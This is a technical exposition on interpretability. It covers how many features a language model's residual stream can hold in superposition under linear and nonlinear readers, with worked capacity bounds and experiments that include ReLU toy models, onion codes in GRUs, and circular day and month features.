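Interference between features can be much greater in the worst case than in a typical case, even in the same stream. Suppose a stream has 4,096 dimensions and holds a million features in random directions. For any one feature, the 20 others that overlap with it most have an average overlap of about 0.068. If a text activates exactly those 20, the reading for the absent feature is about 1.36, which is higher than the reading of 1 it would give if it were fully present and alone. But there are about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ ways to choose 20 features from a million, and very few of them produce this much interference. The number of dimensions a model needs depends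 on whether its readers must be accurate on such texts.

### Nonlinear decoding

Garg and colleagues cite classical nonlinear decoders that need on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions. These decoders come from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a sparse list of numbers from a few linear measurements. The stream is still a weighted sum x = Az, but the decoder selects, from all the lists of feature values that would produce x, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. For a suitable A, this recovers every k-sparse z exactly.

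*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a requirement of about 2k ln(m/k) dimensions for typical lists without negative values, where m is the number of features and k is the number active. For a million features with 20 active, this is about 430 dimensions.

A nonlinear method of writing features can use even fewer dimensions. Li and colleagues describe a code that identifies the k active features with only 2k numbers, the coefficients of a polynomial whose roots mark those features. The coefficients are very large and the differences a reader must detect are relatively small, so the numbers must be more precise.

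### Linear reading of every input

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions linear readers need if every reading must be accurate to within ε on every k-sparse input. The formula for pairs already gives an answer. If all overlaps are below ε/k, then k active features add less than ε to any reading, even if no terms cancel. Substituting μ = ε/k gives

d ≥ (2k²/ε²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ)).

Here δ is only the chance that a random draw of directions is unsuitable, and a suitable draw works for every input. The number of features can still grow exponentially with d, but the required width now grows with the square of k.

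Garg and colleagues (Conference on Learning Theory, 2026) prove that any choice of reading and writing directions needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) · log(m/k) dimensions. Choosing directions more cleverly than at random therefore can't reduce the k² growth by more than perhaps a logarithmic factor.

The proof assumes that d is smaller and derives a contradiction from the table M. An off-diagonal entry is called large if its size exceeds ε/k.

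1. No row can contain 2k large entries. At least k of them would have the same sign, and a text with exactly those k features active would push the reading of a feature that is off beyond ε.
2. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a table with 1s on the diagonal and no large entries elsewhere must have a high rank. M has a rank of at most d, and so does any smaller table made from the rows and columns of a group of features. If d is too small, every group of m/(4k + 1) features must therefore contain a pair with a large entry between them. (The diagonal entries of M are only close to 1, but this affects just the constants.)
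3. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, converts this into a count. If every group of that size contains such a pair, there are at least 2km pairs in total. Spread over m rows, they give an average of 2k large entries per row, so some row has at least 2k, which step 1 ruled out.

The proof does not restrict the angles between writing directions, so it also applies to the unusual arrangements with a shared vector. Putting a threshold after the dot product does not change the growth rate either. The theorem requires ε to exceed √5 · k^1.5/√m, which is 0.2 for a million features with 20 active. It does not specify the constant, so it shows how the width must grow but doesn't give a minimum number of dimensions for a particular model.

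### Linear reading of a typical input

Vompa, whose standard permits occasional failures, fixes a set of k active features, draws the directions uniformly at random, and asks how likely an inaccurate reading is. Each overlap has a variance of 1/d, and large overlaps are at least as rare as the exponential bound for a normal distribution implies. Because the variances of independent terms add, the interference on one feature satisfies

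P(|interference| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−dε²/(2k)).

Applying the union bound to the m readings, instead of to pairs of features, gives

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

in the absence of other noise. The width now grows in proportion to k, as it does with nonlinear decoding. If the model had to reserve half the permitted error for noise, Vompa's formula would ask for four times as many dimensions, although in practice interference and noise can share the same tolerance.

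The formula covers one set of active features and many possible sets of directions, but a trained model has one set of directions and processes many texts. If the choice of active features does not depend on the directions, the formula still implies that the share of texts with a bad reading, averaged over random draws of the directions, is at most δ. With δ = 0.01, at least 90 percent of draws give bad readings on no more than 10 percent of texts.

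### The size of the difference

Suppose there are a million features, 20 are active at a time, the permitted error is 0.5, the failure probability is 0.01, and there is no noise. An error below 0.5 is just enough to tell a yes/no feature's 1 from its 0. The two formulas give:

| Standard | Calculation | Dimensions sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | (2 · 20² / 0.5²)(2 ln 10⁶ + ln 100) = 3,200 · 32.2 | About 103,000 |
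| Typical input | (2 · 20 / 0.5²) ln(2 · 10⁶ / 0.01) = 160 · 19.1 | About 3,100 |

The first figure is larger than the width of any model discussed here, but the second is within the range of widths of current language models. Reducing the failure probability to one in a million raises the second figure to only about 4,500.

Most of the 34-fold difference comes from the extra factor of k = 20, and the rest comes from the first formula taking the logarithm of the number of pairs.

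The first figure is also higher than necessary, because it assumes that all the overlaps could reach their limit at once. We can avoid this assumption by applying Vompa's probability bound to every possible set of active features. Interference is greatest when each active value is 1 or −1, so it is enough to check 2²⁰ combinations of signs for each of the 4 × 10¹⁰¹ sets. The logarithms of these two numbers add 14 and 234 to the 19.1 in the second row, which makes 267, and 160 × 267 is about 43,000. The 234 comes from covering every possible set and grows roughly as k ln(m/k), which explains the second factor of k.

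In a stream with 4,096 dimensions and a million features, the formula that covers every input allows up to 3 features to be active at once, or 5 with this sharper count. The formula for typical inputs allows up to 26. With 20 active features, the typical-input formula allows about 660 million features in the same stream.

The residual stream can hold far more linear features than a single layer can use separately. Garg and colleagues point out that a layer has only as many linear readers as neurons. An MLP with four neurons per dimension would take 16,384 dot products from a 4,096-dimensional stream. Later layers could use the other features, or several features could contribute to the same neuron.

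### Whether typical inputs really need k log m

Vompa's formula gives a sufficient width but doesn't show whether fewer dimensions would be enough. Li and colleagues answer this question for yes/no features with random writing directions and a uniformly random active set. In their setup, a reader takes the dot product of the residual stream with the feature's own writing direction and compares it with a cut-off, using the same cut-off for all features.

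With a cut-off of ½, they find that reading every feature correctly takes 8k ln m dimensions to leading order. Vompa's formula has the same leading term when ε = ½, so it could hardly be improved for this reader. A better cut-off reduces the requirement to

k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln m))².

For a million features with 20 active, the two expressions give about 2,200 and 1,200 dimensions. Inactive features far outnumber active ones, so the highest reading from an inactive feature is likely to be further from 0 than the lowest reading from an active feature is from 1. The better cut-off is therefore above ½. These formulas are exact only in the limit of large k and m, so they are rough guides for k = 20.

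Li and colleagues prove that, below the lower threshold, the expected number of errors grows without limit for any reader whose reading vector and cut-off depend only on its own feature's direction. Linear reading of typical inputs in this setting therefore needs a width on the order of k log m.

Detecting a combination of features takes more dimensions than detecting a single feature. With the best cut-off, a neuron that should respond only when two given features are both active needs k(3√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln m))² dimensions, or about 3,200 in the example. The sum of the two lowest active readings must exceed the sum of the highest active reading and the highest inactive one, so three extremes among the active features matter instead of one. The next layer needs this extra width to benefit from reading linear features directly, but the total width still grows roughly in proportion to k when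 k is small compared with m.

### What has been checked in language models

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* observes that capacity bounds that seem to conflict often differ in the decoder they allow, the distribution of feature values they assume, or the error they permit. A bound that holds for typical inputs and one that holds for every input differ in the distribution they assume. Which of the two bounds suits a language model depends on assumptions that researchers have only partly tested.

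*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* examined 40 published matrices with between 576 and 4,096 dimensions: 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the MLP output weights of one model. With the best linear readers for each matrix, the mean squared interference between pairs of features was 0.6 to 20 percent above the theoretical minimum. Random directions came within 0.05 percent of that minimum.

A small number of features that are hard to isolate account for much of the 20 percent excess in interference. If all features shared the excess equally, the model would need only about 20 percent more width, because the required width is proportional to the variance of the interference. At all ten layers tested, autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of one model came much closer to the minimum than those trained on the real model. The extra interference in the real model therefore seems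 to reflect what it had learned. However, the decoder directions are only estimates of a model's features, and may include some that never become active.

The same paper also gives a number of active features that guarantees every linear reader with a threshold will fail on some combination for at least one feature. This number was between 13 and 45 for the published matrices, 4 to 40 lower than for random directions. Some of the autoencoders, trained on the small language model Pythia-160m, keep 64 features active at a time, so linear readers cannot read every feature correctly in every combination with these directions. If the autoencoders describe the model's features reasonably well, its linear readers must depend on the harmful combinations being rare.

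Independence is therefore the most important assumption, and also the least plausible. Vompa notes that features that occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions. The features active on a text about Christmas are then not random with respect to the feature being read. If five related features each overlap with it by 0.1, they can add 0.5 to its reading, and widening the stream does not help unless those overlaps shrink. Whether this is harmful depends partly on what the reader does after the dot product.

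Evidence on how many features are active per token is indirect. Vompa trained autoencoders with at most 32 active features on one layer of Qwen3-4B, using simple stories. A standard autoencoder accounted for 99.9 percent of the variance, but replacing the model's activations with its reconstructions raised the prediction loss from 1.98 to 2.08. With the same limit of 32, an encoder that found the features one after another raised the loss by only 0.04. Much of the standard autoencoder's added loss therefore came from how its encoder chose and measured features, and 32 per token may be close to adequate for such stories. But Vompa chose the limit himself, and more varied text may need a higher one.

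The formulas also assume that no feature's value exceeds 1. In Vompa's measurements, a few features in the language model had extremely large values, which also inflates the share of variance explained. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, a feature with a value of 50 would typically add 50/64, or 0.78, to other readings, more than the permitted error of 0.5. A model could prevent this by keeping each such feature's direction perpendicular to all the others, which would use up one dimension per feature.

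Nobody knows how many features a language model has, but for typical inputs this matters less than the other unknowns. Going from a million features to a billion raises the number of dimensions needed from about 3,100 to 4,200, whereas doubling the number of active features doubles it.

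## How much the argument depends on the nonlinearity after each read

The number of features that fit in the stream depends on how much interference its readers can tolerate. An MLP neuron can tolerate a lot because its activation function can turn small errors into zero, but some readers pass interference on unchanged. The argument from linear readers concerns only the dot product, so it matters how much of the stream's capacity comes from the nonlinear operation that follows.

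### Packing 20 features into 5 dimensions

Elhage and colleagues studied this in 2022 with two very small networks. They generated lists of 20 features, each 0 with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Each network compressed a list z into five numbers, x = Wz, and tried to reconstruct it with the transpose of W, so each feature was read along the same direction it was written in. One network output Wᵀx + c, where c is a list of constants, and the other output ReLU(Wᵀx + c). Training minimised the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance, which fell by 30 percent from one feature to the next.

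The linear network always kept the five most important features and ignored the other 15, however sparse the features were. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them by letting their directions overlap. The less important features overlapped first. The results were similar with 80 features in 20 dimensions.

The smallest case shows what the ReLU contributes. Suppose a model stores two equally important features, each active 5 percent of the time, in one dimension by writing them in opposite directions, x = z₁ − z₂. With a ReLU, the readings are ReLU(x) for z₁ and ReLU(−x) for z₂. If only z₂ is active, x is negative and the reading for z₁ is 0. Errors occur only when both features are active, which happens in 1 text in 400, and the expected squared error is about 0.0008. The error would be 0.016 if the model kept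 one feature and always guessed the average for the other.

Without the ReLU, z₂ changes the reading for z₁ whenever z₂ is active, and the error rises to 0.032. Shortening the vectors reduces the error to 0.016 at best, so a linear network gains nothing by storing both features.

A ReLU removes negative interference by itself, and adding a negative constant before it lets it remove small positive interference too. When Elhage and colleagues put five sparse features into two dimensions, the directions formed a regular pentagon. With vectors of length 1, each feature has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, only one is active, the vectors are long enough to multiply every reading by 1.45, and the constant is −0.45. The reading is then 1 for the active feature and 0 for its neighbours, and the ReLU changes the other two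 readings from negative to 0. Readers with a ReLU can therefore recover five features exactly from two dimensions if only one is active at a time, whereas linear readers can recover at most two exactly.

This arrangement can still fail when two features are active at once. If they are not neighbours, both read 0, and the inactive feature between them reads 0.45.

### Why a threshold does not help in the worst case

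In 2026, Garg and colleagues proved that a threshold does little to reduce the width a model needs to read every possible text correctly. Their Theorem 12 gives each yes/no feature i a reading direction bᵢ and a threshold tᵢ, and requires bᵢ · x to exceed tᵢ exactly when the feature is on, for every text with at most k active features. If k is less than √m, the lower bound on the width grows roughly with the square of k, as it does without a threshold.

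This proof differs from the earlier one only in its last step. We can rescale each reading direction so that the reading is 1 when only its own feature is active, so the cut-off must be below 1. If the stream is too narrow, some feature has large overlaps of the same sign with k others. When these overlaps are positive and each is above 1/k, a text with those k features active gives the first feature a reading above 1 even though it is inactive.

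Corollary 13 extends the result to neurons. A neuron that adds a constant to a reading and then applies an activation function that never decreases cannot reverse the order of two readings. If a feature's reading is 1.36 on a text where the feature is off and 1 on a text where it is on, no such neuron can give a positive output only when the feature is on. The corollary covers ReLU but not GELU, SiLU or gated units. It also doesn't cover decoders that combine several neurons, which Garg and colleagues leave for future work.

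This result uses a different measure of success from the toy networks, so it need not conflict with the finding that they depended on the ReLU. The toy networks minimised squared error, summed over all features and averaged over texts. Theorem 12's criterion is that each feature falls on the correct side of its cut-off on every text. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* calls features "ReLU-linear" if their combined error after a ReLU is small on average, which is close to the toy networks' standard.

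The distinction matters most when there are many features. In the earlier example of a million yes/no features in 4,096 dimensions, with 20 active at a time, a typical reading is off by only 0.07, so a cut-off of 0.5 almost always gives the right answer. But the squares of a million small errors add up:

| Decoder | Expected squared error, summed over all features |
|---|---|
| Always output 0 | 20 |
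| Dot product r | About 4,900 |
| Dot product r, rescaled as well as possible | About 19.9 |
| 2 · ReLU(r − 0.5) | About 0.4 |

The ReLU reduces the total error by a factor of more than 10,000. It does not help on an unlucky text where the reading for an absent feature is 1.36, because the formula in the last row then outputs 1.72. A cut-off applied to the plain dot product would detect the same features, so the linear accessibility of an individual feature does not depend on the ReLU. The ReLU is needed to add up a very large number of readings without the errors overwhelming the result.

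### Readers that pass interference on

Elhage and colleagues included the ReLU because a real network applies an activation function when it computes with features. MLP neurons do this, but not every reader in a transformer does.

The value path has no nonlinearity after its read, so when an attention head copies a feature to another position, it also copies any interference in the dimensions it reads. Suppose a head reads 64 of 4,096 dimensions and 20 features of length 1 are active. One lies entirely within those 64 dimensions, and the other 19 point in random directions. Each of the 19 has on average 1/64 of its squared length in the dimensions the head reads, so the head also copies unwanted vectors whose squared lengths add up to about 0.3, compared with 1 for the feature. The head cannot remove this interference, but an MLP at the destination can remove some of it.

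The unembedding has no cleaning step before the logits either. A row that turns a reading of 1 into a logit of 5 also turns interference of 0.07 into 0.35, which multiplies the token's odds by 1.4. The softmax makes low-scoring tokens improbable, but it does not remove errors from the log-odds. Earlier MLPs can't fully remove the interference, because they write their cleaned results back into the same stream, where the directions overlap again. They can help by erasing features that the unembedding doesn't need, which leaves fewer active features to interfere.

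Queries and keys are an intermediate case. The softmax over positions suppresses those whose attention scores are low relative to the others. If one position scores 5 and 1,000 others score 0, the favoured position receives only 13 percent of the attention. If its score rises to 10, it receives 96 percent. A head can therefore suppress small interference in its scores by making the correct score much larger, provided the interference doesn't grow with it.

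### Storing features and computing with them

The toy decoder uses one ReLU per feature, so decoding a million features would take a million neurons. A typical MLP in a 4,096-dimensional model has 16,384. A layer that computes with more features than it has neurons has to use each neuron for several features, which researchers call computation in superposition.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* studies how to compute "a and b" for every pair of m yes/no features. Using one neuron per pair would take m(m − 1)/2 neurons. The paper instead connects each neuron to a random set of features, with weights of 1 and a constant of −1, so that the neuron is active when at least two features in its set are on. To check whether a and b are both on, a later reader averages the outputs of the neurons whose sets contain both.

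Suppose there are 16,384 neurons and each neuron's set includes any given feature with probability 0.05. Any two features, a and b, then share about 41 neurons. If only a and b are active, all 41 output 1. If only a and an unrelated feature c are active, the only neurons among the 41 that respond are those whose sets also contain c, so the average output across the 41 is about 0.05. But if 20 features are active, including a but not b, the average rises to about 0.95, almost the same as when only a and b are active. With this many neurons, the method works only if very few features are active.

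For a fixed number of active features, the required number of neurons grows as a power of log m if every input feature has its own coordinate, and roughly as √m if the inputs are themselves in superposition. The abstract gives a larger figure, m^(2/3), which matches the paper's theorem for deep networks. In deep networks, the construction needs the error-correcting layers mentioned earlier, and a network of width d can then handle roughly d^1.5 features per layer. For d = 4,096, this is about 260,000 features before logarithmic factors, far fewer than the stream can store.

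The paper also proves that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes all these pairs linearly accessible. A probe can therefore find "a and b" in a model that has never learned to use the combination. Successful linear probing is evidence that a later component could read a feature in one step, but not that any component does.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves limits on computation that hold for any activation function. Suppose a network must be able to compute any given list of m′ "ands". Different lists require different weights, so the weights must hold on the order of m′ log m′ bits. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, a layer with n inputs and n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n "ands". Allowing the network to be wrong on a limited share of inputs does not change this growth rate.

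A million features form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so specifying one pair takes 39 bits. An MLP with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 neurons has about 134 million weights. At 16 bits each, they could specify at most about 55 million pairs, even if every bit were usable. The previous construction is consistent with this counting argument because it computes the same complete set of pairs every time, and the information about which pairs matter is in the weights of later readers.

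Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to their limit, using about √m′ · log m′ neurons per layer. It assigns each "and" a random set of neurons, sends both inputs to that set and subtracts 1, so the neurons respond strongly only when both inputs are on. Averaging over the set and applying further ReLUs then removes the noise. The basic version assumes that at most two input features are active. For v active features, the required width grows by a factor on the order of v · 2^v · log m, and v · 2^v alone is about 21 million when v = 20. The growth rates are therefore a better guide to language models than the construction itself. However, Adler and Shavit report that later work found the same routing method in small networks trained by gradient descent.

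*Compressed Computation* (2025) separates two difficulties that these constructions combine. The inputs to a computation may overlap, and the model may also have too few neurons and weights for all the computations it needs. The paper argues that real models very probably face the shortage of neurons even if they can compute in superposition. If so, the capacity of the stream is a poor guide to how many features a layer can use. Adler and Shavit suggest the number of parameters as a better estimate.

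### Decoding over several layers

A model can also spread the reading of a feature over several layers. This could let it pack features more densely than linear reading allows, because each layer can correct errors left by the previous one.

Suppose three features have writing directions a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and a₃ = (0, 1). No nonzero reading direction in two dimensions is perpendicular to both a₁ and a₃, so a linear reader for feature 2 always responds to feature 1, feature 3 or both. If feature 1 has a value of 3 and the others are inactive, then x = (3, 0), and reading each feature with its own writing direction gives 3, 1.8 and 0. An iterative decoder takes the largest reading, subtracts 3a₁ from x, and reads the remainder, which is (0, 0), so the false reading of 1.8 for feature 2 disappears.

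Vompa argues that language models may do something similar, because transformers can provably implement iterative decoders of this general kind. The theorem he cites concerns sparse-recovery problems given to the transformer in its context, not the decoding of its own residual stream. The standard decoders also keep an estimate for every possible feature. A single MLP has too few neurons to do this for a million features, so a transformer would have to decode a smaller group at a time or share neurons between features.

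The potential saving also depends on which texts the model has to handle, and is largest if it must handle every possible text. For typical texts with 20 of a million features active, the earlier estimates were 430 dimensions for a nonlinear decoder and 1,200 for linear readers with the best cut-off. Iterative decoding might therefore save about two thirds of the width, but it would need extra layers.

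Vompa's experiments show that iteration sometimes helps an outside decoder. He trained sparse autoencoders on activations from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A single-step encoder explained 70 percent of the variance and added 0.056 to the prediction loss. An encoder that found features one after another did better, as it had on Qwen3-4B, explaining 76 percent and adding only 0.020. But a different iterative method, which revised all its estimates together, increased Qwen's added loss from 0.10 to 0.13 after 16 iterations. Vompa attributes this to a few extremely large feature values in Qwen, which are better subtracted one at a time. These results concern decoders that he trained, not the models' own layers.

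### Interference that helps

Thresholds and iterative decoding both treat interference as noise, but *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* shows that interference can be part of the signal when features tend to occur together.

The simplest example is two features that always have the same value. Let the stream have one dimension, with x = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, and let both reading directions be 1/√2. Each reading is (z₁ + z₂)/2, which is exact when z₁ = z₂. Half of each reading comes from the feature itself and half from interference. The reader needs no ReLU, even though the two writing directions are identical rather than perpendicular.

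More generally, if the values of m features vary along only d independent directions, a linear decoder can recover all of them from d dimensions. Real text comes close enough to this for the effect to matter. In the paper, autoencoders with a final ReLU learned to compress lists recording which of 10,000 common words appear in a Wikipedia passage. The months of the year formed a circle, and a linear decoder explained 98 percent of their variance, although none of their directions were perpendicular. "Christmas" lay near "December", so the presence of "December" helped the model recover "Christmas".

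The ReLU remained useful for many words. In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder explained at least half the variance for the 522 most frequent words, but another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder to reach this level. Reconstructing some words depended on both context and the ReLU. The model could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word present, but other words improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the passages containing "Beatles". When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative constant suppressed the false reading.

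Elhage and colleagues had already found that their toy networks made correlated features perpendicular when there was enough space, placed them close together when there was less, and merged them when there was less still. The newer paper finds that weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, also favours shared directions. Recovering m separate features with a ReLU requires vectors whose squared lengths add up to about m, whereas a linear projection onto d shared dimensions requires a total of only d. At 800 dimensions, clusters of related words were weak without weight decay and reappeared with it.

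This especially matters for values and the unembedding, which have no threshold to remove interference. They could read correlated features accurately even when the writing directions are far from perpendicular. However, the evidence comes from autoencoders that must use the same direction for reading and writing, while a transformer can learn separate ones. Readings also become less accurate when features that usually occur together don't. In the example with two matching features, a text with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0 produces a reading of 0.5 for both. Vompa suggests that a model that relies on helpful interference might fail on phrases like "Christmas in July".

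## Do networks use nonlinear codes when the reader allows them?

If linear readers are the reason features end up as directions, a network with a more capable reader should be freer to store features in other ways. Researchers can test this by changing the reader and retraining the network. They can also look for unusual codes in trained networks and work out which component reads them.

### An MLP in place of the unembedding

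Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, replacing its linear unembedding with an MLP. In this arithmetic, a divided by b is the number that gives a when multiplied by b, ignoring multiples of 97. For example, 28 divided by 25 is 5, because 5 × 25 = 125 = 97 + 28. The researchers also trained a linear probe on the hidden states that the MLP read, without letting the probe affect the rest of the model.

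The MLP head reached about 95 percent accuracy on validation problems, and the linear probe reached about 20 percent. Guessing would give 1 percent, so the probe recovered some of the information the head could use, but not most of it.

Earlier researchers had found that transformers trained on modular arithmetic often arrange the numbers in a circle, called a Fourier representation, so that addition becomes rotation. Division can work the same way if the numbers are ordered by their exponents as powers of 5. Every nonzero number is a power of 5 modulo 97, and dividing two powers subtracts their exponents. For example, 28 is 5³ and 25 is 5², so their quotient is 5¹. In the run where the probe failed, the embeddings did not form a circle. With some other random seeds, the model did develop a Fourier representation, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs.

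Saurez and colleagues do not report how many seeds they tried or how many gave each result, and they do not report a matched model with a linear head. The missing comparison hardly matters for the probe, because a linear head is itself a linear probe. If a model with a linear head is 95 percent accurate, then some linear map recovers 95 percent of the answers from its final hidden state. The comparison matters more for the circle, because a linear head could also read the answers from 97 separate directions. Without the comparison, we can't tell whether linear heads make circles more common.

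The experiment shows that a network can solve a task without making the answer linearly readable at the input to an MLP head. But an MLP head is one more hidden layer followed by a linear output, so the model still has to make the answer linearly readable one layer later. This fits Hewitt's objection that a whole MLP block can decode much more than a single linear map.

The probe succeeded in some runs even though the head did not require a linear code, and this also needs explaining. Saurez and colleagues present the experiment as an alternative to a theory by Yibo Jiang and colleagues, who attribute linear structure to gradient descent and the training loss. The mixed results are compatible with both accounts. Training may often favour linear codes, and a linear reader rules out the nonlinear exceptions.

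### The same data with and without a ReLU

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* compares, on a much smaller scale, two autoencoders that differ only in whether a ReLU follows the final linear map. Each compresses 12 features into m dimensions and reconstructs them. The correlations between the features follow a circle, as they do for the months of the year.

The linear autoencoder always used the directions along which the data varied most, which preserved the circle. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder did the same. With six to ten dimensions, it instead arranged the features in pairs that point in opposite directions, as in the earlier example x = z₁ − z₂. Twelve features make six pairs, and each pair needs one dimension, so the switch came as soon as all the pairs fit.

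The nonlinear reader therefore changed the code, but only when the alternative fitted. An MLP neuron could read these pairs in one step, but a value map or the unembedding could not separate the two features in a pair.

### Nonlinear queries

Karbevski changed a reader in the middle of the network by adding a nonlinear step to the query computation. When projections are linear, the preceding MLP has to compute combinations such as "anger and question".

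In his modified model, the query is

q = (x + f(x)) / 2,

where x is the input to the attention layer and f is a small MLP. The hidden layer of f has half as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so its two matrices contain as many weights as the query matrix they replace. With d = 768 and 12 heads, this gives 384 neurons, or 32 per head. Keys and values stay linear. The change could relieve the stream of combinations that only queries use, but not of those that keys or values also need.

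Karbevski also gives a geometric version of the argument. The query, key and value vectors at one position together contain 3 × 768 = 2,304 numbers. If all three maps are linear, these numbers always lie in a flat space of at most 768 dimensions. A nonlinear query raises the limit to 1,536, but he leaves open whether a trained model uses the extra dimensions.

The 2.40 percent improvement is hard to interpret, even though every model saw the same 29 billion tokens in the same order. The learning rates differed, and the comparison lacks a control model whose query is simply x, trained at the same high rate. Karbevski notes that such models tolerated about three times the standard learning rate in earlier work. Some of the improvement could therefore come from removing the query matrix rather than from adding a nonlinearity.

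Karbevski did not measure any features, so his results do not show whether the code in the stream changed. The loss could have fallen even if the stream stayed just as linear. A direct test would look for combinations that queries use, such as "anger and question", and check whether linear probes recover them less well in the modified model than in the standard one. The test needs both models because successful probing in one does not show that any component uses the combination. He has published his checkpoints, so others could run this test without training new models.

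### Onion codes in recurrent networks

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, provide clearer evidence that the code depends on the reader. They studied gated recurrent units (GRUs), which process a sequence one token at a time and store what they have seen in a single vector h of N numbers. At each step,

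new h = (1 − z) · old h + z · u,

where u depends on the current token and the old h. The gate z contains a number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate, which determines how much of that coordinate to overwrite.

The networks had to read up to nine random symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them in order, so h had to contain the whole sequence when the output began. Networks with at least 512 coordinates gave each position in the sequence its own subspace. Swapping the contents of these subspaces between two sequences swapped the corresponding symbols at least 91 percent of the time on average. The same intervention almost never worked in networks with 48 or 64 coordinates, although they repeated 95 to 97 percent of sequences correctly.

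In the small networks, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each new symbol entered h at a smaller scale than the one before. A symbol's vector pointed in the same direction wherever the symbol appeared, and the vector's length encoded the position. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer at a time.

A one-dimensional example shows how this works. Let each symbol be +1 or −1, and let each position have 0.4 times the scale of the one before, as in a toy model that Csordás and colleagues built. The sequence (+1, −1, +1) becomes

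h = 1 − 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.76.

This is positive, so the first symbol is +1. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.24, so the second symbol is −1. Adding 0.4 leaves 0.16, so the third is +1. The method works for any sequence because the later symbols can never add up to more than 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … = 0.67, which is too little to change the sign of the first.

As h falls from its highest value to its lowest, the second symbol is +1, −1, +1 and then −1, so no threshold on h identifies it. The code resembles the packed bits z₁ + 2z₂, with a scale factor of 0.4 instead of ½.

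Csordás and colleagues present onion codes as a counterexample to the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. In Garg and colleagues' terms, onion codes are a counterexample to linear accessibility but not to linear representation, since the toy model still stores a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one for each combination of symbol and position. The small GRUs also came close to linear representation. In networks with 64 coordinates, adding a learned vector that depended only on the old symbol, the new symbol and the position successfully replaced a symbol 87 percent of the time.

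### Changing the GRU's reader

When a GRU repeats a sequence, it normally receives each symbol it has just produced as its next input, which identifies what to subtract from h. Csordás and colleagues also trained networks without this feedback. They tested how well various probes could recover the sequence from h. The table gives average accuracies over five runs for networks with 64 coordinates.

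| Probe | Network trained with feedback | Network trained without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | 89% |
| MLP | 4% | 95% |
| GRU without feedback | 25% | 98% |
| GRU with feedback | 98% | 100% |

Network size and task were the same in both columns. Only the feedback during output differed, and it determined whether a linear probe could read the memory. This is a better controlled test than replacing the unembedding with an MLP, because both versions were trained and the results cover several runs. It also shows that a nonlinear reader can't necessarily read every nonlinear code. An MLP probe did little better than a linear one on the onion code, which suits a reader that can remove one symbol before looking for the next.

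The number of coordinates also mattered. In networks with feedback, a linear probe reached 99 percent accuracy with 1,024 coordinates but only 31 percent with 128. Without feedback, it reached 98 percent with 128. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, so a network with 64 coordinates cannot give each combination its own perpendicular direction. An onion code needs to distinguish only 30 directions at several scales.

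The small networks used a nonlinear code when they were short of space and their reader could decode it with little computation. Larger networks with the same reader used linear subspaces. This fits the view that linear features take the least computation to read, but that networks don't have to use them.

It is less clear how far the result applies to transformers. Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar codes could emerge in them, since language models have to fit an enormous number of features into a relatively small residual stream, but they did not test this. A transformer repeating a sequence can attend to the original tokens, so it has little need to compress them into one vector. An onion code also makes it hard to read the fifth symbol without first removing the four before it, whereas a transformer's components often need only one feature.

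### Days and months on a circle

Large language models also contain codes that look nonlinear at first. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders and examined the shapes each group formed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year lay in order around circles.

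Two coordinates might hold two unrelated features rather than one two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Real activations meet this condition only approximately, so the team measured how close each group came. The circles were among the highest-scoring groups in GPT-2.

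To test whether models use the circles, researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day problems and 125 of 144 month problems correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 8 day problems right, about what guessing would give. A model may therefore have a clear geometric structure without being able to use it for a given task.

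Engels and colleagues then changed the representation of the day or month inside Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They fitted a linear map from the activations to points on a circle, moved the point to a different day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. The circle therefore carried most of the information the models used about the day.

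### Reading one day from seven

A reader aimed at Tuesday also responds to the neighbouring days. The table lists its reading for each of the seven days, which are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1.

| Day | Angle from Tuesday | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0° | 1 |
| Monday, Wednesday | 51° | cos(2π/7) = 0.62 |
| Sunday, Thursday | 103° | −0.22 |
| Saturday, Friday | 154° | −0.90 |

The highest reading for any day other than Tuesday is 0.62, so a threshold of 0.81 separates Tuesday from the rest with a margin of 0.19 on either side. One ReLU neuron can also produce an exact yes/no value, since ReLU(reading − 0.62) / 0.38 is 1 for Tuesday and 0 for every other day.

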